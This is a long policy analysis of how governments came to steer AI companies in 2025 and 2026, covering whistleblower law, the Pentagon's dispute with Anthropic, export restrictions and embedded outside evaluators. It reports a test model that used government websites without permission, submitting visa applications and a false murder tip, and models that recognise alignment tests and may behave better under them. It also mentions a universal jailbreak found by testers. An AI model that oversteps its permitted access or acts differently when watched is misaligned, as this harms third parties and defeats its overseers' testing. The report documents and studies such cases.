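Figures on ordinary complaints are scarce and discouraging. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that an unfinished official review had examined 190 claims of reprisal at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower only once, and that case took 742 days. Some of the other claims were surely weak, and the review predates recent reforms, but a researcher deciding whether to file a complaint would still take that record seriously.

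Security officers also have a reason to want better reporting channels. DeVine notes that employees who distrust the official process are more likely to stay silent or to leak. A project that protected its internal critics might therefore have fewer leaks.

### Britain and China

A British researcher would have fewer protections in some respects. Employees of the intelligence agencies fall outside the country's main whistleblower law, and nobody can claim its protection for a disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act of 1989. In 2002 Britain's highest court ruled that David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, could not defend his leaks by arguing that they served the public interest. The maximum sentence under the Act is only two years. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner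 to hear complaints, but Parliament included neither in the National Security Act of 2023.

In China, a researcher could complain to superiors or to the Communist Party's discipline inspectors, but not to a body independent of the party. People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions can continue after they leave their jobs. Giving secrets to foreigners can lead to life imprisonment. Even unclassified warnings can be risky. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang after he privately warned colleagues about a new virus at the end of 2019. He later died of the virus, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only after his death.

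Chinese officials could still act very quickly on a researcher's warning about a deceptive model, but the researcher would depend entirely on their willingness to listen.

### The two cases step by step

The table assumes that the researcher is an American citizen and that the secret customer is an intelligence agency.

| Step | Private Californian company | Same company after classification |
|---|---|---|
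| Asks an outside expert to check the result | Possible within days if the company agrees | Expert needs a clearance, a sponsor and a need to know |
| Discusses it with foreign colleagues on the team | Usually allowed | Normally a crime |
| Complains inside the company | Protected; large companies must offer an anonymous channel | Protected if the person told is an authorised recipient |
| Reports it to the government | State Attorney General or a federal authority | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees |
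| Shows that the danger is serious enough | More than 50 people or $1 billion at risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A serious problem in an intelligence activity, or a substantial and specific danger |
| Waits for someone to stop the model | No state official has clear power to do so | Head of the agency can, but may want the model finished |
| Loses the job | Can sue; company needs clear and convincing evidence | Relies on reviews whose findings the agency can reject |
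| Loses access to the work | Can look for a similar job elsewhere | Loss of clearance may close off all similar work, with little court review |
| Publishes a paper | Needs the company's permission | Needs the government's permission as well, for life |
| Tells a reporter | Risks dismissal and a lawsuit | Risks up to ten years in prison for each count |

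## Government control of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 and what prompted it

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The order resulted from a contract dispute, not the war with Iran, which began the next day when the United States and Israel attacked. On 1 March Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

### The main steps and the reasons officials gave

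The table lists the main steps by which the US government gained influence over AI companies and their suppliers. The last column sorts the reasons into sabotage, theft, misuse, military need, money and, in one case, accident.

| Date | Step | Reason officials gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Government takes a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel | Taxpayers should get shares in return for subsidies | Money |
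| January 2026 | Pentagon strategy demands the right to use AI for any lawful purpose | Military advantage | Military need |
| 27 February and 3 March 2026 | Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blacklist Anthropic | Anthropic wanted to rule out some military uses | Military need |
| 1 May 2026 | Eight companies agree to put AI on classified military networks | Better tools for the armed forces | Military need |
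| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to government tests of new models before release | Risks to national security, such as hacking | Misuse |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order sets up early government access to models that are good at hacking | Cyberattacks, and theft of American technology | Misuse and theft |
| 5 June 2026 | Memorandum says suppliers must not be able to switch off military AI | Reliable weapons, and rivals copying American models | Military need and theft |
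| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department restricts exports of two Anthropic models | A claimed jailbreak | Misuse |
| 9 October 2026 | Task force says companies must report incidents | An Anthropic test model had misused government websites | Accident |

Officials did not give sabotage by a rival state as their main reason in any of these cases. They may have had undisclosed reasons, but a foreign threat is usually an easy justification for a government to offer, so they would have had little reason to hide one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the administration's measures as a way to secure American dominance in AI.

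### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to businesses and governments. Debris from another strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the attacks forced all three offline and interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. These were probably the first data centres that a state had deliberately attacked from the air, although people had spied on and hacked data centres before.

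Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target, and that Iran wanted to identify how such centres supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. This seems inconsistent with RUSI's account, in which only debris hit the site. Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

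Iran had some basis for connecting AWS with the war. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's Claude, and Kahn cites reports that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the attack on Iran. Nobody has shown publicly that any of this work ran in the damaged buildings, and RUSI's analysts think Iran almost certainly did not know whether it did.

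They suggest three motives. Iran may have wanted to scare foreign investors away from the Gulf states and make those states use up scarce air defences. It may have hoped to disrupt military computing, or at least to warn the companies that provide it. And it may have wanted ordinary people in the Gulf to feel the war when their payments failed.

None of these motives is to stop someone from building a more powerful AI, so the strikes are poor evidence for MAIM. Iran, already under bombardment, hit American property within its reach. The strikes are much better evidence that data centres are easy to damage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, pointed out that an attacker could take one offline by knocking out some of its cooling units.

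AWS advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the war zone, an option that a country with all its AI computing in one guarded compound would not have. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said companies expanding in the Middle East might need missile defences. RUSI's analysts wanted governments to consider whether to require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres and what the companies should owe in return.

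The American government did offer more protection three months later. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The officials could share intelligence about threats, help vet staff and improve the physical security of data centres. These measures cover much of what a company cannot do for itself. The officials also had to plan new high-security computing facilities for running advanced AI, which resemble the government-owned data centres that Nevo proposed.

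It is unclear how much the Gulf strikes influenced this. The only attack on AI companies that the memorandum names is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the aim as protection from "foreign theft and manipulation", and manipulation could include sabotage. But the partnerships are voluntary, and the memorandum does not make help conditional on companies giving up control.

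The United States therefore seems to have responded to the strikes with a little more protection, but no obvious increase in state control or secrecy. The strikes were a weak test of whether an attack would lead to a government takeover, because the damaged buildings were in other countries, where the US government could hardly have taken them over, and no company reported losing a frontier model. A strike on a training site in Texas might have led to a very different response.

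### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government used its power much more aggressively against Anthropic, once the military's favoured AI supplier. The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Claude was for a time the only AI the department allowed in classified settings.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that the government rejected any restrictions. Officials argued that a supplier had no right to veto lawful military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore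 partly about safety and whether the developer or the customer should judge it.

Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which would have come close to a takeover. Instead, Trump's order of 27 February, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court called the government's record justifying these measures "slim".

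The law that Hegseth used defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a product that the government depends on. Congress was mainly worried about foreign spies, but Hegseth applied the law to an American company because it might restrict how the military used its model.

The courts have disagreed about whether the designation of Anthropic was legal. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while the case continued. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In August the California court ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

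On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026) and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

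In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

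Anthropic lost a customer when it was blacklisted, but it still chose what to build, so the government had not taken it over. Other companies, though, could see what might happen to them if they refused the Pentagon. The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

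The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Officers have good reason to want this rule, since a company's objections should not shut down a system during a battle. But the rule applies to safety problems as well as ethical objections. If Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that a model in military use was deceiving its operators, the company could warn them but could not withdraw the model on its own authority.

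### Early access under a secret threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, which had found thousands of weaknesses in software and could work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes this as the background to Trump's executive order of 2 June, and reports that an early draft asked companies to give the government access up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed set the maximum at 30 days.

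Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids or banks, for example, can fix their software before criminals get a similar model.

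The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses this and presents the order as a partnership with industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Officials worried mainly that people would use AI to attack other targets, whereas under MAIM the AI project itself is the target.

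Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two strongest models, so a company that declined to take part would still have had reason to worry. Officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave them early access to a cybersecurity model that month. The Cairo Review says several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects such cooperation. If they are right, companies may treat a voluntary review as nearly a condition of release.

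The government has kept much of the arrangement secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August the government showed a draft of the detailed framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but had no plans to publish it. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public does not know which models the framework covers, what the threshold is or which partners get early access.

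Some of this secrecy makes sense. A realistic hacking test might use software flaws that the NSA has not disclosed, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test. The reason for keeping the list of trusted partners secret is less clear, and a small developer not involved in the discussions might not know that the rules applied to it. The government made parts of its AI oversight secret because officials were worried about hacking, without any rival having threatened a data centre.

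### How much company work has become classified

Eight companies agreed in May to deploy their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The full text of the OpenAI and Google agreements is not public, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*.

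These agreements classify what the military does with a model, but not necessarily how the company made it. OpenAI can sell a model to the public while a copy runs on a secret network. Outside researchers can test the public version, and some of the faults they find will also affect the military copy. But they cannot find faults that appear only when the model works with secret data or weapons, and military users who notice such faults may be unable to tell the researchers.

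The government could go further without taking over a company, because the June memorandum lets agencies customise commercial models or develop AI themselves when security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the policy is secret.

There is no public evidence that any leading company has moved the training of its main models into a classified programme. For now, the known classified work is mostly testing and use. This lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a small secret project could escape notice. A programme that absorbed most of a company's researchers would be much harder to hide, since customers would notice when new models stopped appearing.

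### The intelligence director's task force

Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from outside the intelligence agencies, including the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the heads of the consumer-protection and federal personnel agencies. Trump said it would also consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, according to Fortune.

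The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force would commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The task force had apparently published no report by early December.

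Its most important act so far came before the charter. Anthropic disclosed on 8 and 9 October that one of its models had used government and other systems without permission during testing. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, 19 of them in August. Philadelphia police had also received a false tip about a murder. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had hacked its systems.

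The task force responded that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. They did not explain what would happen to a company that ignored them. California's SB 53 allows more time for reporting but is easier to enforce because violations carry a fine.

The reporting system that Michael is supposed to build could help officials spot similar faults at several companies. But other developers may never learn from the reports if only security officials receive them. In the Anthropic case, the task force demanded "full transparency" with the public and the affected organisations, and the company published an account of several incidents the same day. An intelligence official can apparently push a company to be more open, at least when the incident embarrasses the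 company rather than the government.

### The Cairo Review's four triggers

The Cairo Review predicted events much like these. The first three levels on its scale now exist in some form: companies report incidents (visibility), officials have restricted exports (conditional permission), and the military runs models on secret networks (operational integration). The levels did not arrive in order, since Claude was doing classified work before the government asked for early access to new models.

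Some of the article's four triggers for deeper control have also begun to appear. The article treats Mythos as an early case of a dangerously capable model, especially because Anthropic held it back from general release. The October disclosures showed a mild loss of visibility, because officials learned of the visa applications weeks or months after the model sent them.

Military dependence is another trigger. The article predicts that once the armed forces rely on AI for targeting or cyber operations, the government will demand guaranteed access and the power to override the supplier. The June memorandum contains roughly that demand. The last trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a large loophole in controls on offshore computing, or evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

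A destructive attack on an American training site would surely count as a geopolitical shock, but the article does not give it as an example. It separately mentions a catastrophic cyber incident and a major military crisis as conditions that might justify full nationalisation. Leaving out sabotage reflects one analyst's judgement about what is likely, and does not prove that the US government would ignore it.

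The article's forecasts have been fairly accurate since the summer. It predicted that the dispute over the June export controls would strengthen the case for compulsory reporting, and four months later the task force announced a reporting duty, though a different incident prompted it. It also argues that the government will extend its authority more through improvised responses to crises than through new laws. Sabotage could then matter, because an improvised response depends heavily on the particular crisis.

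### How China steers companies it does not own

The Chinese state can steer AI companies because they need its approval for their models, and may also depend on it for computing power and on state-owned enterprises for customers. An official who controls these can change a company's plans without buying shares or issuing an order.

The Chinese government is expanding this kind of influence. The Cairo Review describes a push for large state-owned enterprises to invest in computing and collaborate with AI companies. The current five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services, evaluation of models and national monitoring of computing capacity. But a 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private firms, and the government's "AI Plus" policy is meant to spread AI throughout the economy instead of confining it to a weapons programme.

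Chinese officials have practical reasons not to nationalise the country's best AI laboratories, which depend on young researchers with other job offers, on open research networks and on freedom to experiment. If the state took over a laboratory and its researchers left, the laboratory might no longer be able to compete. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that an American takeover would drive away foreign talent.

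The article lists five conditions that might lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- An indispensable company resists official guidance.
- AI causes a serious safety or political incident.
- China faces war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its computing supply.
- The United States crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with other priorities.
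- Companies use foreign computing or capital in ways that put them beyond the state's control.

War or a crisis over Taiwan, which is on the Chinese list but not the American one, comes closest to a threat of sabotage. Even then, the article predicts stricter licences, compulsory government access and more party officials inside companies before formal seizure. These measures could make a laboratory much more secretive without changing its owner, which is one reason outsiders might miss a Chinese takeover.

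American policy may push China toward tighter government control of its AI companies. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the presence of the company's engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit its use of AI. Some American analysts already regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. If officials on both sides act on these assumptions, each government may tighten its control in response to the other, although neither has threatened an attack.

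### Speed and testing at the Pentagon

Whether state control would bring more care depends partly on which officials are in charge. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI, a technology it expects to redefine military affairs over the next decade. In it, Hegseth told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. He also wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and counted testing and certification requirements among the obstacles to remove.

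Alignment matters less in a program that summarises documents than in one that selects targets, and an army that adopts useful tools too slowly could also lose lives, so the strategy is not obviously reckless. Aschenbrenner, however, expected a government project to use its lead to stop and investigate worrying results. The head of the department that would probably protect such a project, and might run it, had written that delay was the greater danger.

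The June memorandum is more balanced. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders research and standard testing methods to achieve this. It also calls for an annual review of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. Yet it replaced a Biden memorandum that it described as a source of burdensome bureaucracy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

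Good rules also need people to apply them, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, because the officers buying a weapon have an interest in hearing that it does.

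Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons. Most of its work had nothing to do with AI, and the armed services still run their own tests of military AI. But the services are also the customers for the weapons they test. The groups that reviewed the safety of nuclear bombs before 1990 had the same weakness, and known faults stayed in the stockpile for years.

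## Outside testing, cross-border exchange and staff dissent in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon shrank the office that independently tests its weapons. By the autumn of 2026, by contrast, the leading AI companies had begun to let outside testers work in their offices. A classified programme can take away only the scrutiny that companies already allow, so how much is lost depends on how well that scrutiny works now. The same goes for exchange between countries and dissent among staff.

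### Testers with company laptops

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is using it internally, often long before its release. Its example is a recent incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which the problem arose at a much earlier stage of development than outsiders would normally have tested. The paper adds that the danger also depends on the company's monitors and on how managers respond to warnings, and that testing the model alone can't assess either. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

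Companies started to give outsiders more access earlier in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test the most capable models they had in house and read the models' unedited reasoning.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to get "employee-like access". Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

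Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the agreement.

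Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It admitted that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or settled how to fund them. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. A non-profit can meet that standard of independence more easily than a consulting firm that has a billion-dollar joint programme with the company to protect.

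### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's principles for such work, which included time to fix problems before anyone published them. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

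Apollo Research has the largest role that the announcements describe in detail. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether models do so in tests or in daily use at the company, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

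METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside models as they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

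Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee tells it in conversation, such as that a team ignored an alarm, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say that OpenAI declined.

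NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but also welcomes it, since the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to act. The fact that OpenAI granted access voluntarily is good evidence of its willingness, but relying on voluntary access is also the main weakness of the whole system, because a company can legally withdraw access that no law required it to grant.

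### What METR learned about Anthropic's speed

Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

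METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) summarised this as twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the test scores, so what had been a year's progress might take anywhere from four to eleven months. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

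Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring than its private one. The risk report it published in August acknowledged that its research had sped up considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

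METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the narrow categories in the October terms. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR on whether 1.1 or 2.9 is nearer the truth, though the table shows them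 how much they are taking on trust.

An October review shows why a count of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block its publication entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, but the three reviewers had relied only on the company's internal report, so there was less to remove. The 11-week team saw far more material and could publish a smaller share of it.

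If the project had been classified, six METR researchers with clearances could have made the same calculation and sent it to the official in charge. Members of Congress with the right clearances might also have seen it, but the public would probably have had no figure.

A government afraid of sabotage would also have an honest reason to suppress the finding, since a rival could learn from METR's headline alone that an American company was doubling its pace. That fact could be both the most useful one to the public for judging the danger and the most likely to provoke an attack.

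In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra, the METR evaluator who writes Planned Obsolescence, argues for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Cotra points out that an auditor normally checks a company against an agreed standard, and that AI safety has none. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Someone has to develop the standards, and outside researchers can't help without seeing the evidence.

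If Cotra is right, AI evaluators have no equivalent of the settled physics that the Navy's reactor inspectors could rely on. In that case, a programme classified in 2027 would lose more from secrecy than one classified after the science had matured.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes his letter, which covered foreigners in the United States and abroad and expressly included Anthropic's foreign employees.

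Lutnick's letter cited technologies essential to national security. The underlying disagreement was about a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. The Cairo Review mentions reports that Amazon Web Services, which sells Anthropic much of its computing power, had alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic argued that the flaw was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

Anthropic could not easily obey the order as written, because a customer's address doesn't reveal their nationality and a firm in Chicago may employ Canadians. So it cut off all customers, including Americans.

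The suspension lasted 19 days. It was still in force when President Macron of France met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian. RUSI found no conclusive result from the summit beyond news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. Access began to return on 1 July. By then, according to SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a critical commentary, a government agency had reviewed and approved the settings of the filters that block requests for help with hacking. SpeechMap calls this regulation in all but name, arguing that Anthropic would not now dare to loosen the filters on its own.

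Someone who admires state discipline could defend much of this. Officials had the model taken offline within days of hearing about a possible danger, which no Californian regulator has clear power to do. The model came back with filters that someone outside the company had checked.

But the order applied only to foreign nationals, and the jailbreak would have worked equally well for an American criminal. The order covered a British engineer at Anthropic who was trying to fix the vulnerability but not a hacker in Ohio, who lost access only because Anthropic went further than Lutnick had asked.

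The amount of safety work the order interrupted is not publicly known. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company assigns researchers to teams of five without regard to nationality, and three in ten of its researchers are foreign nationals. The chance that a team has no foreign member is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In roughly five teams out of six, at least one member would lose access to the model the team was studying, and nobody could safely show that person the results.

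The shutdown also cut off outside researchers, regardless of nationality, because academics often test commercial models as ordinary customers. It was prompted by an alleged jailbreak, but for 19 days it kept most of the people who might have found other jailbreaks from looking for them. RUSI's research found that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find jailbreaks.

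The order is the closest precedent for a classified programme, although it was not a classification decision and ended after three weeks. A classified programme would also exclude foreign staff and outside testers, but there would be no reason to lift the exclusion so soon.

### Britain tests an American model

Foreign testing of American models resumed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic had also noticed that Mythos 5.2 said this more often than its other recent models. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, so the 96% figure is a reason for caution about any good result, including the institute's own.

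British testers have also found faults that a company then fixed. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reported that the British institute and its American counterpart found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching only that flaw. The company had given the testers several versions of its defences and much inside information, and they would have found less without this access.

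Mythos 5.2 came out less than five months after Lutnick's order ended. The British test shows that the June exclusion did no lasting damage to this relationship, but not that Britain has a secure right to test American models. The institute depends on Anthropic to invite it, and Anthropic depends on Washington to tolerate the testing.

Even a classified American project might still involve the British. Under a 1958 agreement, cleared scientists from the two countries share secret nuclear weapons design information, and they could do the same for AI. The European Union would have more difficulty getting access. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models under a published law, whereas Washington's June executive order sets its threshold in secret. But the European law does not apply to AI built exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it might not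 cover a classified programme.

### The network of institutes and the road to China

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. They have run joint tests, mainly to compare methods. One in 2025 examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and hacking. A tester in Singapore may find that a safeguard that works in English fails in another language.

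The network continued after Britain and the United States dropped "Safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain replaced the word with "Security" in early 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose mandate RUSI describes as reoriented around national security. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Measurement is a more modest aim than safety, but it is easier to defend to security officials, and countries can share methods more easily than models.

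None of this gives a Chinese laboratory a way to tell an American one about a fault. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who traveled had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

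The Chinese authorities apparently feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the United States would detain an executive to gain leverage. Neither fear concerns sabotage. These researchers worked for private companies, so China was able to restrict some foreign contacts without first taking over a company or classifying its models.

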